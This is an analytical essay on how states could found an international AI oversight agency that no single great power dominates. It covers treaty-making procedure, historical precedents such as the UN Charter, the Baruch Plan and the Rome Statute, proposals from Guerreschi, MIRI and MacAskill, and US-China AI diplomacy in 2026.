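# How to found an international AI agency that no single great power controls

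## What a founding process is and how one power can dominate it

An international AI agency would be an organisation of states that oversees the most capable AI systems, for instance by setting safety rules or inspecting the data centres where firms train them. A treaty would create it, as treaties created the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. This treaty, its charter, would set the agency's powers, organs and voting rules.

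States bargain over a charter once and then live with it for a long time. In 1945 the UN Charter gave five states (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) permanent seats on the Security Council and a veto over its decisions. Any amendment to the Charter needs the ratification of all five, so each can block an attempt to remove its veto. Eighty-one years later the five seats remain, with Russia holding the Soviet one, although India, Japan, Germany and Brazil have campaigned for permanent seats for decades.

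A charter negotiated on one power's terms can therefore fix that power's advantage for generations. The worry with an AI agency is that one party could dominate it, meaning that the party could get its way or block everyone else through votes, control of the draft, information or threats to stay out. That party could be the United States, China, another leading state, or an AI firm that knows more about the technology than the delegates do.

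### From invitation to entry into force

A new body's constituent process is the whole sequence of steps by which it gets its charter. Many of the legal rules for this process are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 treaty about how states make treaties. The rules leave many choices open, and most of the politics is over those choices.

1. Invitation: a government, a group of governments or the UN General Assembly calls a founding conference, the meeting of states that negotiates and adopts the charter. States that agree on terms among themselves before the invitations go out (a founding coalition) start with an advantage.
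2. Mandate: the conveners state what the conference may produce. A mandate for a forum that shares research leads to a very different charter from a mandate for an inspectorate with access to data centres. Each government also gives its delegates written authority to negotiate, and private instructions on what they may concede.
3. Draft: somebody writes a first text. Delegates propose changes article by article and put contested wording in brackets until they settle it. Whatever nobody contests stays in.
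4. Adoption: the conference fixes the final wording. Under the Vienna Convention this takes two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Many conferences prefer consensus, under which one determined objector can hold up the text. Adoption binds nobody.
5. Signature: a government signals that it intends to join. It must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but it is not yet a party.
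6. Ratification: each state decides at home whether to join. In the United States two thirds of the senators present must agree; in China the decision lies with the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. President Wilson got much of what he wanted in the covenant of the League of Nations and then lost the vote in the Senate, so the United States never joined.
7. Entry into force: the charter becomes binding on the states that have ratified it once its own conditions hold. Usually the condition is a number of ratifications. Some treaties also name particular states that must ratify, and each of those states then has a veto over the whole project.

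A power that loses at one step can try again at the next. If it fails to keep an inspection clause out of the draft, it can oppose the clause at adoption, sign the treaty but not ratify it, or insist beforehand that the treaty cannot take effect without its ratification. Reforming only one step, such as by making conference voting fairer, may only move the obstruction to a later step.

### Treaty negotiations and constituent assemblies

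In an ordinary treaty negotiation, delegates speak for their governments and no state can be bound without its consent, so the text tends towards what the most reluctant of the important states will accept. This works tolerably well for a trade agreement, because a state that walks away keeps what it had before. It works less well for an institution with oversight powers, because the states with the most to hide or lose can hold out for weak oversight.

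A constituent assembly has a mandate to create an institution and makes decisions by a rule that gives no member a veto. The clearest cases come from inside countries. Under the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, any amendment needed the agreement of all thirteen states. The convention that met in Philadelphia in 1787 wrote a new constitution that would take effect among the ratifying states once nine had ratified. Rhode Island, which had sent no delegates, could no longer stop the others, though it remained outside until it ratified in 1790. The case is a slightly awkward model because Congress had called the convention only to revise the Articles, so its members exceeded their mandate when they removed the veto.

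A conference of sovereign states can outvote a great power on a treaty's text but cannot make it a member, because a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The 1998 Rome conference, which founded the International Criminal Court, went about as far as a conference of states can in overriding a great power. It adopted the court's statute by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions, over the opposition of the United States. The statute entered into force four years later, but the United States, China and Russia have all stayed out.

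Rome's value as a precedent depends on what the new body has to do. The International Criminal Court can try people for crimes on its members' territory without US help, although it struggles to arrest anyone a great power protects. An AI inspectorate would need to enter buildings, and because most of the important ones are in two countries, it would need those countries' consent to inspect them.

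The main argument for giving great powers a veto at the founding is that they would not take part without one, and an agency without them would govern very little. But the veto secures only their presence at the talks. A power can use it to weaken the charter and then decline to ratify what is left. As a compromise, the conference could adopt the charter by a qualified majority and leave each state free to refuse membership. No single state could then block the text, but a great power could still stay out of the agency.

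### Four routes to dominance

The most visible way for one power to dominate is through its votes. If a proposal needs a share *q* of the votes to pass (the quota), any member with more than 1 − *q* can block it alone. At the International Monetary Fund, the most important decisions need 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States, with about 16.5 per cent, can block them alone.

The calculation changes when each state has one vote. If all 193 UN members vote and the quota is two thirds, a proposal needs 129 votes. A blocking minority (a group large enough to keep the proposal from reaching the quota) needs 65 states, so a great power would have to find 64 allies. This is a real constraint, but a state that can offer aid, security guarantees or AI chips may well find them.

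A power can also dominate the process earlier and less visibly, by controlling the draft. In 1944 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China drew up an outline of the United Nations at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington, and the fifty states that met in San Francisco the following year worked from it. Drafters have an advantage because a text is hard to change. Where an amendment needs two thirds of the votes, the author of an article can keep it with just over one third. Small delegations are at a further disadvantage because they may have too few lawyers to notice in time what an article does.

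A party can also win by knowing what the others will accept. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, American codebreakers read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, so the US negotiators knew that Japan would settle for six tons of battleships for every ten American tons, and they held out until it did. Superior expertise gives a party a similar advantage, because a delegation that cannot judge whether an inspection method would work has to rely on someone else's judgment.

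The last route is the threat to stay out. After the United States refused to sign the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, other states rewrote the convention's deep-sea mining rules in 1994 and reserved a council seat in the new seabed authority that only the United States could fill. It has still never joined. This threat is the hardest to counter because the conference's own rules do not affect it. Delegates can change the quota or give the drafting to a neutral secretariat, but a state that does not need the agency can still stay out.

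### Why AI makes the problem harder

The computing power that an AI agency would oversee is concentrated in very few countries. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gives figures from the first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts. The panel's report, published in July 2026, estimated that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has roughly 15 per cent.

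All other countries together have the remaining tenth. An agency that could inspect only its members' territory would reach about a quarter of that computing power if every country except the United States joined, and about 85 per cent if every country except China joined. By this measure, the United States' threat to stay out is much stronger than China's. China's threat still matters, because American officials would have an obvious reason to refuse limits on their own firms if Chinese firms faced none. Middle powers, the states with real economic or technical weight other than the United States and China, have little computing power to withhold. Their strength at a conference would have to come from their numbers and from agreeing among themselves.

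These shares are a rough guide, because they cover only the largest machines and a machine's users may be in another country. Chinese companies rent computing power in data centres abroad, and on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict the practice, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The US government also decides by licence which advanced American chips China may buy. The United States therefore has unusual leverage, since it can influence how much computing power a rival has while the two are negotiating.

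Models are less concentrated than machines, at least by simple count. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* credited American institutions with 40 notable models in 2024, Chinese ones with 15 and European ones with 3. That count is now two years old, and "notable" is a wider category than "frontier", which means the most capable current systems, so it does not give the present American or Chinese share of frontier models.

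The leading developers are also private firms. When France hosted the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, it invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and Mistral AI, and the leaders discussed regulation with technology executives over a working lunch. Tanner and colleagues call the invitation unprecedented. They also describe a US executive order of 2 June that sets out a voluntary framework under which developers may give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a new model before its release. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. If an American delegation promised international inspectors access to unreleased models, it would be promising something this framework does not guarantee even to the US government. Congress could change that by law, but until it does, the firms have a say in what the United States can offer.

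AI could also advance a great deal during the negotiations. The UN panel estimated that the length or difficulty of the software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months. If that continued through a three-year negotiation, this measure would grow at least 35-fold and perhaps 500-fold. Delegates would be writing rules for systems that nobody had seen when their governments gave them instructions.

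Rapid change gives the parties different incentives. A state in the lead has reason to fix the terms early, while a state that expects to catch up has reason to wait, or to suspect that any early charter would keep it behind, as the Soviet Union suspected of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Uncertainty could in principle help, because a state that does not know whether it will be ahead in ten years has some interest in rules it could accept if it were behind. But the United States has three quarters of the largest machines' computing power, so this argument probably carries more weight in Beijing, Brussels or Delhi than in Washington.

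### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

As far as public reporting shows, no negotiations have begun to found an AI agency that would include both the United States and China. There is a UN forum with no mandate to write a treaty, a US-China dialogue about risks and incidents, and a smaller organisation that China proposed and the United States has not joined.

The UN forum is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could take part, alongside companies, researchers and civil society groups. The General Assembly has so far mandated only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The United States took part at working level, and its representative spoke mainly about AI adoption and economic growth. In a later Brookings discussion, some participants saw the Geneva meeting as the first real chance for governments of the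 Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the exchanges abstract and the next steps unclear.

Among the groups that sent in written views during the preparations, only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most of the others ranked safety first. If poorer states come to a founding conference wanting computing power and training above all, a great power that can supply both could offer them in exchange for votes on inspection or on seats in the governing council, the smaller body of member states that would run the agency between full meetings.

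The scientific panel that reported to the Geneva session has a three-year remit. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to make policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise the evidence. That restraint has some value for a founding process because it would give delegates without large technical staffs a source of facts that belongs to neither great power, though they would still have to work out what the facts imply for a charter.

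The current US-China talks began in September 2026, when the two countries' trade negotiators also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On 26 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a session due in November, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

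Much about the channel is still undecided. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, asking whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the line. If AI agents from one country got into the other's infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents have already got into websites elsewhere, it is unclear how that country's government would convince the other that it had not ordered an attack.

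*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, a social media account of China's state broadcaster, named three directions for the US-China talks in November: a common grading of AI risks, rules on which incidents each side must report and how fast, and a wider framework in which more countries have a voice. A side that failed to report an incident would face consequences. Such rules would be closer to a treaty than anything the two governments have announced. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the more modest aim of exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release.

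Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. No written statement from the talks includes this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called in general terms for AI to remain under human control. Without an agreed text, neither side can hold the other to much.

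The November session of the dialogue was separate from the leaders' meeting. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, said that the two sides had confirmed it for the 27th, but no other report gives that date. News searches up to 4 December found no account of a meeting or result, so it is unconfirmed whether the session took place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

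Even a productive session would be a long way from a founding conference. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, as calling an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chan also thinks that Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in the American lead. If so, the lead that makes Washington more willing to talk would also let it set the terms.

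One group of states is founding an AI organisation without waiting for the United States. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). Its stated purposes are to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI safe, fair and beneficial. China proposed the organisation in July 2025, hosted the signing and will host the headquarters in Shanghai.

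## Who calls the founding conference and who is invited first

The government that calls a founding conference chooses the guest list, the date and the mandate, and can agree on much with its allies beforehand. At Yalta in February 1945, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to invite states that had declared war on the Axis by 1 March. Turkey and Egypt did so in the last week of February, when it made almost no military difference, and got seats at the UN's founding conference in San Francisco. Poland, whose invasion had started the war in Europe, sent no delegation because the great powers could not agree on which Polish government to recognise.

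Governments and researchers have proposed four options for who should start an AI agency. The first members could be a group of smaller states, the United States and China together, a coalition of American allies, or a single great power that invites others into a body it has designed. Whoever starts can write the terms while few others are involved. States that join later have less to negotiate, and the last can only choose whether to join.

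### Many states first

In *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention* (2024), Rufo Guerreschi, a former technology entrepreneur who campaigns for a global AI treaty, and Roberto Savio, a journalist, propose that smaller states begin without the great powers. As few as seven states from different parts of the world would design and promote a constituent process. Dozens more would join, and together they would set the rules for a constituent assembly's election, conduct and approval before convening it. The charter would become binding once 65 per cent of the participating states ratified it.

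The United States and China could join at any point, on equal terms or with moderately more decision-making power. Guerreschi and Savio think the members would gain even if neither joined, because as a group they would have more leverage over the great powers in trade and safety rules. The assembly would also set up a public-private consortium to build safe, highly capable AI, so that members had something of their own to offer.

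An earlier version of the plan, Guerreschi's *Towards an Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications* (2023), proposed a two-month assembly in Geneva in 2025, which the United States or China could join only if both accepted. This condition would have stopped either power from controlling the assembly in the other's absence, but it would also have let each keep the other out by declining its own invitation. The 2024 plan has no such condition.

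The model for this is a meeting at Annapolis, Maryland, in September 1786. Virginia had invited the other American states to discuss trade, which Congress had no power to regulate under the Articles of Confederation. Twelve delegates from five states came, too few to agree on anything of substance. Alexander Hamilton drafted their report, which asked all thirteen states to send delegates to Philadelphia the following May with a broader mandate. Several states named delegates before Congress endorsed the idea in February 1787. By then an armed revolt of indebted farmers in Massachusetts had persuaded many doubters that the Articles were failing. The Philadelphia convention wrote the Constitution in just under four months.

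A meeting too small to decide anything can still issue the invitation to one that can. That part of the precedent would carry over to AI, but the rest of the analogy is weak. The thirteen states had just fought a war on the same side, and they shared a language, a legal tradition and a Congress. The United States and China are nuclear-armed rivals whose militaries plan for war with each other.

Guerreschi and Savio want small and medium-sized countries to take the lead, but Virginia, the most populous American state, called the Annapolis meeting, and Pennsylvania and New York attended. When Rhode Island held out after the Constitution took effect, the US Senate passed a bill to cut off its trade, and Rhode Island ratified within two weeks. That kind of pressure works on the smallest member of a group, but a founding majority could hardly apply it to the United States, which has most of the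 computing power.

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is a closer precedent. In October 1996 Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a ban, and Austria wrote the first draft. The United States joined the negotiations only for the last round, in Oslo, where it asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula and a delay before the ban took full effect, but the conference refused. In December 122 states signed, and the United States, China and Russia stayed out.

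The latecomer at Oslo could change almost nothing, as advocates of this order of invitation would hope. But the landmine ban could achieve much without the great powers because its members had their own mines to destroy, whereas an AI agency without the United States and China could inspect only about a tenth of the world's computing power. If its members later wanted to inspect the rest, they would probably have to reopen the charter, as the members of the Law of the Sea Convention did with its seabed mining rules in 1994.

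### The United States and China first

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) start with the two powers whose consent matters most. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their agreement would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades.

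The agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese firm DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than about $500,000 worth of advanced AI chips, at 2025 prices, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict some research, because better algorithms could make up for fewer chips.

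The United States and China would lead the coalition. They would at first be the only members of its executive council, but could later admit others with significant power over AI development. Other countries would have two reasons to join: security and access to computing infrastructure. If these did not persuade them, the coalition could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupt a project to build superintelligence.

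The argument for this order depends on how quickly other developers would catch up if the leaders stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years. Every country therefore has to join eventually, but the agreement is worth little until the United States and China have joined. Scher and colleagues also want few parties to have a say in amendments, so that the rules can change quickly when the technology does.

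A state that joined later would find the limits, research bans and inspection methods already in place, though it might still win some changes. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to an eighteen-nation committee in Geneva. Over the following months, the states without nuclear weapons won a promise of disarmament negotiations and firmer language on access to civilian nuclear technology. They also had the treaty's unlimited term cut to 25 years, after which the parties would decide whether to extend it. But they could not change which states were allowed to keep nuclear weapons. India refused to join and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

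An agency founded this way would meet the literal test that no single great power controls it, because each of the two could block the other. That might do little to reassure the other 191 members of the UN, because two powers that lead in AI share a commercial interest in keeping everyone else behind, and outsiders would find it hard to tell a safety limit from a limit on competition. This order also works only if both powers want the agreement at the same time. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

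Guerreschi has himself moved towards this order. *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (Guerreschi, January 2025) argued against relying on the United States and China to define the treaty. He wrote that outsiders could not judge the two countries' progress until they published a finished text, and that other states would refuse to comply with very strict bans and oversight they had no part in defining.

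By early 2026 Guerreschi was arguing that even a perfect treaty signed by a hundred nations would not matter unless the United States and China signed it too. He thought Xi was unlikely to accept a treaty led by others and Trump certainly would not. He also expected superintelligence soon, which left little time to gather dozens of states. Since Xi had repeatedly called for global AI governance, Guerreschi concluded that Trump was the one to persuade, and that he could then lead a treaty jointly with Xi.

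The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which he runs, described this as a "major strategic pivot" from broad engagement with states to persuading the people who influence Trump. It reports that it made more than 85 contacts on an American tour in October 2025 and now has working channels to four of the twelve people it most wants to reach.

"Pivot" overstates the change, because the January 2025 text already appealed to Trump and Xi and offered the great powers more weight in the negotiations. No group of states has convened a constituent assembly for AI, so the change isn't evidence that one fails in practice. An organisation that spends about $7,500 a month has to choose whom to talk to, and reaching a dozen influential Americans costs less than reaching dozens of foreign ministries.

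It does show that one of the assembly's most committed advocates stopped believing the great powers would join after others did. But his earlier objection still applies to his new plan. He says carefully designing the treaty-making process would help prevent an authoritarian result, but the two leaders would decide how much of that design to accept.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The coalition takes its name from the 1946 plan written by the United States, which was then ahead in nuclear technology. That January, the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission of twelve states. In March, a US government committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal recommended an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run the dangerous facilities itself, because inspectors alone could not keep up with national programmes.

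President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the idea, and Baruch added a system of punishments. On 14 June he told the commission that no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the agreement. The United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and, within three months of the treaty taking effect, destroy all existing ones, which at that time were all American. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the commission would work out international controls afterwards. Gromyko insisted on keeping the veto, although Guerreschi and Savio describe both plans as free of it.

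Moscow had reason to care about the veto because it expected to be in the minority in any UN body. On 30 December 1946 the commission approved the substance of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The majority could not turn that vote into an agreement. In 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed the commission's reports in the Security Council, and in August 1949 it tested its own bomb.

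Dropping the veto clause probably would not have saved the plan. Acheson thought the clause was a mistake because only war could stop a great power that broke the treaty, whatever the voting rule. The sequence was a more serious problem, because the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. American forces tested two more at Bikini Atoll that July. Stalin had ordered a crash programme the previous August and may never have accepted foreign inspectors on any terms. Historians still disagree about whether a better offer existed.

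An American text on AI would face the same difficulty if it required China to accept inspection first and trust the United States to slow down later. MIRI's draft avoids this by applying the same limits to both countries. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would have to give up its lead, which is a large part of why Washington would be reluctant to sign.

### A coalition of allies first

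American allies could instead agree on terms among themselves before they bargain with Washington. The philosopher William MacAskill works through this order in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he presents as unfinished work. Members of the organisation he describes would jointly build AGI, which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people, and would stop frontier training outside the project. An inspectorate would be a different kind of body, but the same order of entry could serve it just as well.

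A small group of democracies other than the United States would first form a coalition. Advocates in the United States would then prompt Washington to open talks, and the coalition and the United States would strike a deal before inviting everyone else. Besides the United States, MacAskill's founders are Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with it, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which make essential parts of the chip supply chain. He would encourage China to join later because he presumes the United States would not accept it as a founder. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely.

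The coalition's members could gain leverage by threatening to stop supplying chip-making equipment, to sell it to China instead, to close their markets to American AI or to build a rival project. MacAskill admits that much of this is far outside what governments would consider today. He expects them to behave differently if they believe AGI is close and that they could lose all influence once another country has it.

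He adds that the threats need not be very credible, because the United States would keep a majority of the votes and give up little. This is probably right, but a coalition that asked for more, such as an equal say over inspections in American data centres, would need threats that Washington believed.

MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. European governments set up a joint negotiating body in 1963, before they settled terms with the United States. They accepted American dominance in the 1964 agreement but made the agreement interim, and the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 reduced the American share of the vote. MacAskill's draft treaty would also be interim. Its members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

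By the time the Intelsat talks reopened, European governments were funding their own satellites, which gave them bargaining power. The other founders of an AI agency might have none after AGI. MacAskill proposes shared kill switches for the data centres to guard against an American takeover, and the renegotiation would depend heavily on whether those switches worked.

The coalition is also weaker than its membership suggests. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so by leaving it out the coalition gives up the strongest threat it could make through the supply chain. Japan, South Korea and Germany rely on American military protection, which Washington could bring into the talks. And the United States can offer terms to each ally separately before they organise.

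Middle powers have begun to discuss acting together. At Davos in January 2026, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney urged them to do so. He spoke of cooperating with other democracies on AI to avoid depending on great powers or the largest technology firms, but he did not propose a founding conference.

### One great power invites the others

China and the United States have each started to build a group around themselves. China's, the World AI Cooperation Organization, already has a founding agreement, which Russia's foreign ministry has published. Anna Sytnik (2026) describes the agreement's terms in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, an opinion article for the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Any state may join, and the organisation deals only with civilian AI. Each member has one vote in the council, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority.

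The number of signatories had grown from the original 29 to 38 by 12 August. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed at a single ceremony on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). No member of the G7 or the European Union has signed. China became the first country to ratify the agreement in November, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). On 18 November the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported that Russia's government had also accepted it. It is unconfirmed whether the agreement has taken effect.

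If all 38 signatories join, a proposal will need 26 votes to pass, so any 13 members will be able to block it. China cannot dominate that council by its vote alone, but it has other means. It hosts the headquarters and is the depositary, which receives each state's notice that it has joined. Sytnik points out that the charter creates no independent scientific body and no compulsory arbitration. The charter also lets the organisation take voluntary money from states, companies and individuals, with no limit on what any one donor can give and no public register of gifts.

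China has also promised 5,000 training places to developing countries and an early-warning system for severe weather to 30 states. Poorer members may find it hard to vote against the country that provides them, even if all votes are formally equal. Sytnik sits on Russia's BRICS expert council, so she has no obvious reason to be hostile to the project, but she writes that it has yet to prove it is truly multilateral.

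A latecomer to this organisation would have the same vote as a founder, which is more than MIRI or MacAskill offers most states. But it would have little influence over the headquarters, purposes or funding rules, because the charter would already have set them. If the United States joined, it would have one of 39 votes in a body that its rival proposed and hosts.

The American group, Pax Silica, deals with supply chains. Eight governments attended its launch in Washington in December 2025, and the United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands held back from signing its declaration, according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*. On 15 November 2026 the United States signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, with nine partners: Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and, this time, the Emirates, as VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of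 Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow a week later. As of early December, there was no confirmation that they had signed.

The signatories promise to protect both the technology and materials that go into AI and infrastructure such as ports, energy and computer networks. VOA reports that they will cooperate against theft and smuggling. The State Department's summary, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), lists five proposed working groups, including one on security and resilience. A declaration like this is much less than a charter, and the summary does not mention a council, a voting rule or any inspection of AI developers.

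Even so, Pax Silica affects the politics of a founding conference. Four of the eight allies MacAskill proposes as founders have signed the San Francisco Declaration, and two more are listed as expected to sign. The United States is therefore gathering much the same coalition that he wanted to form without it, and is setting the agenda from the start. Allies that have joined a supply-chain agreement with Washington will find it harder to threaten the American supply of chip-making equipment.

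China's foreign ministry responded to the declaration by objecting to closed and exclusive groupings. The State Department had said at the launch that Pax Silica was not meant to isolate any country. But Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that states could lose their place in Pax Silica if they also join the Chinese organisation. Kazakhstan would be the first test case, since it joined Pax Silica in June and signed the Chinese agreement in July. The warning is still a draft, and Kazakhstan has broken no rule of either group.

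If both powers let states belong to both groups, the states that do could convene the founding conference, which neither great power can do. Singapore has signed the San Francisco Declaration and is considering China's invitation. India has signed the declaration but stayed out of the Chinese organisation, which seven of the eleven BRICS countries have signed up to. A meeting of such states could follow the useful part of the Annapolis example. It would agree on a date, a mandate and equal terms for the two powers, and leave the charter to a conference that both powers could attend from the first day.

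This order looks the most promising for an agency that no single great power controls, because neither Washington nor Beijing would have issued the invitations and both would join before the text was finished. Its weakness is that both could ignore the invitation, and Washington could do so more easily because it has the larger share of the computing power. If either group requires exclusive membership, there will also be few states left that can call the meeting.

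### A conference called by a capability threshold

Governments may also disagree about when to meet, since states ahead in AI and states behind have different reasons to hurry or wait. MacAskill has separately proposed that governments settle the timing in advance by defining a threshold that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, so much that institutions cannot keep up. A panel of leading experts would use technical and economic measures to decide when the threshold has been crossed.

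The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month once the panel declared the threshold crossed, and would hold a convention during that month. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and refrained from aggression such as stealing model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system. The delegates would draft several treaties on subjects including limits on AI development, new weapons and resources in space.

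MacAskill sees several advantages in waiting for the threshold. The danger would be clearer to politicians, and delegates could use better AI systems to help them think. If the United States were more than a month ahead, it could pause briefly without losing its lead. It might also prefer a convention to the risk of frightened rivals stealing its models, cutting its chip supply or attacking its data centres.

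He accepts that the United States would probably still decide the outcome, and that giving other countries more power would make the plan less feasible. In this version, the other countries provide input. The order of entry is therefore American-led, but the United States would have committed to issuing the invitations before it knew how strong its position would be.

A president could withdraw that commitment, and an administration that expected to gain most from the next month of development would be under pressure to do so. Whoever appointed the panel's members would also influence the date of the conference. Other countries could attend only if they had verifiably paused, so inspectors would have to start work before the conference had agreed on them.

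A month is also very short. The San Francisco conference took two months in 1945, although the great powers had already written an outline. The Rome conference on the International Criminal Court took five weeks in 1998, after more than two years of preparatory meetings. Delegates with four weeks to finish several treaties would have to work from drafts written before the threshold was crossed, and they would have little time to change them.

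## Who controls the draft and how the conference adopts it

Whoever writes the first draft has an advantage because delegates need time and votes to change it. The size of this advantage depends on the majority needed to approve the original wording. At the 1956 conference on the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), delegates needed a two-thirds majority to change the draft but only a simple majority to approve it. If all 82 participating states voted, amending an article took 55 votes and approving it unchanged took 42. The San Francisco conference of 1945 required two thirds for every article, amended or not. Just over a third of the voting delegations could therefore strike out an article, but they would have needed two thirds to replace it.

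### The posts that shape a text

The chair of a conference decides who speaks, when to end a debate and when to call a vote. A chair who also writes the compromise text has far more power. The Law of the Sea conference, which ran from 1973 to 1982, opened with a long list of rival proposals and no draft. In 1975 it asked the chairs of its three main committees to write one text each. According to the United Nations (2014), the chairs had no instructions on substance and could pick from the proposals or write something new. The UN calls their power "enormous" because delegations found the texts hard to alter and the chairs largely decided whether to revise them.

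A great power can control this post by getting one of its own diplomats elected, or someone whose government depends on it for aid or protection. The Law of the Sea conference elected presidents from Sri Lanka and then Singapore. From 1977 it forbade its officers to revise the text unless a change had widespread and substantial support, though somebody still had to judge how much support was enough.

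A drafting committee normally checks wording, cross-references and translations. The Law of the Sea conference barred its committee from negotiating substance, which was sensible because a change of substance can look like a change of style. For example, replacing "shall have access" with "may request access" would remove an AI inspectorate's right of access to a data centre. A conference can guard against this by giving every region and official language a seat on the committee, and by sending any change of meaning back to the delegates who negotiated the article.

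The secretariat circulates drafts, keeps the records and advises the chair on procedure. The United States ran it at the San Francisco conference. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James, 2024) describes how Alger Hiss, a State Department official, supervised a large staff as the conference's secretary-general. Less than five years later, an American jury convicted Hiss of perjury for denying that he had given government documents to a courier for Soviet intelligence. So a secretariat supplied by one power may not be safe even for that power. An AI conference could use UN staff instead, but few of them could judge a technical annex on inspecting computer chips.

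Most hard bargains happen in small closed groups because 150 delegations cannot draft a sentence together. The San Francisco conference divided the charter among twelve technical committees under four commissions (United Nations, *The San Francisco Conference*), too many for a small delegation to follow. Meanwhile, the five great powers settled their common positions in the American delegation's hotel penthouse. At the end of the 1998 Rome conference on the International Criminal Court, Singapore complained that a small group of countries had written provisions in the last hours, according to a United Nations press release summarising the closing speeches, *Statute of Court Adopted by Non-Recorded Vote of 120 in Favour* (1998). Mexico also objected to the lack of transparency. Reserving seats for each region would make such groups fairer but also larger and slower.

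### Consensus, two thirds and delayed voting

Under Article 9 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), all the states that took part in drawing up a treaty must consent to the adoption of its text. The exception is an international conference, where two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt the text, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. Ten allies drafting a charter among themselves would therefore all have to agree, but a large conference could adopt one over any single member's objection.

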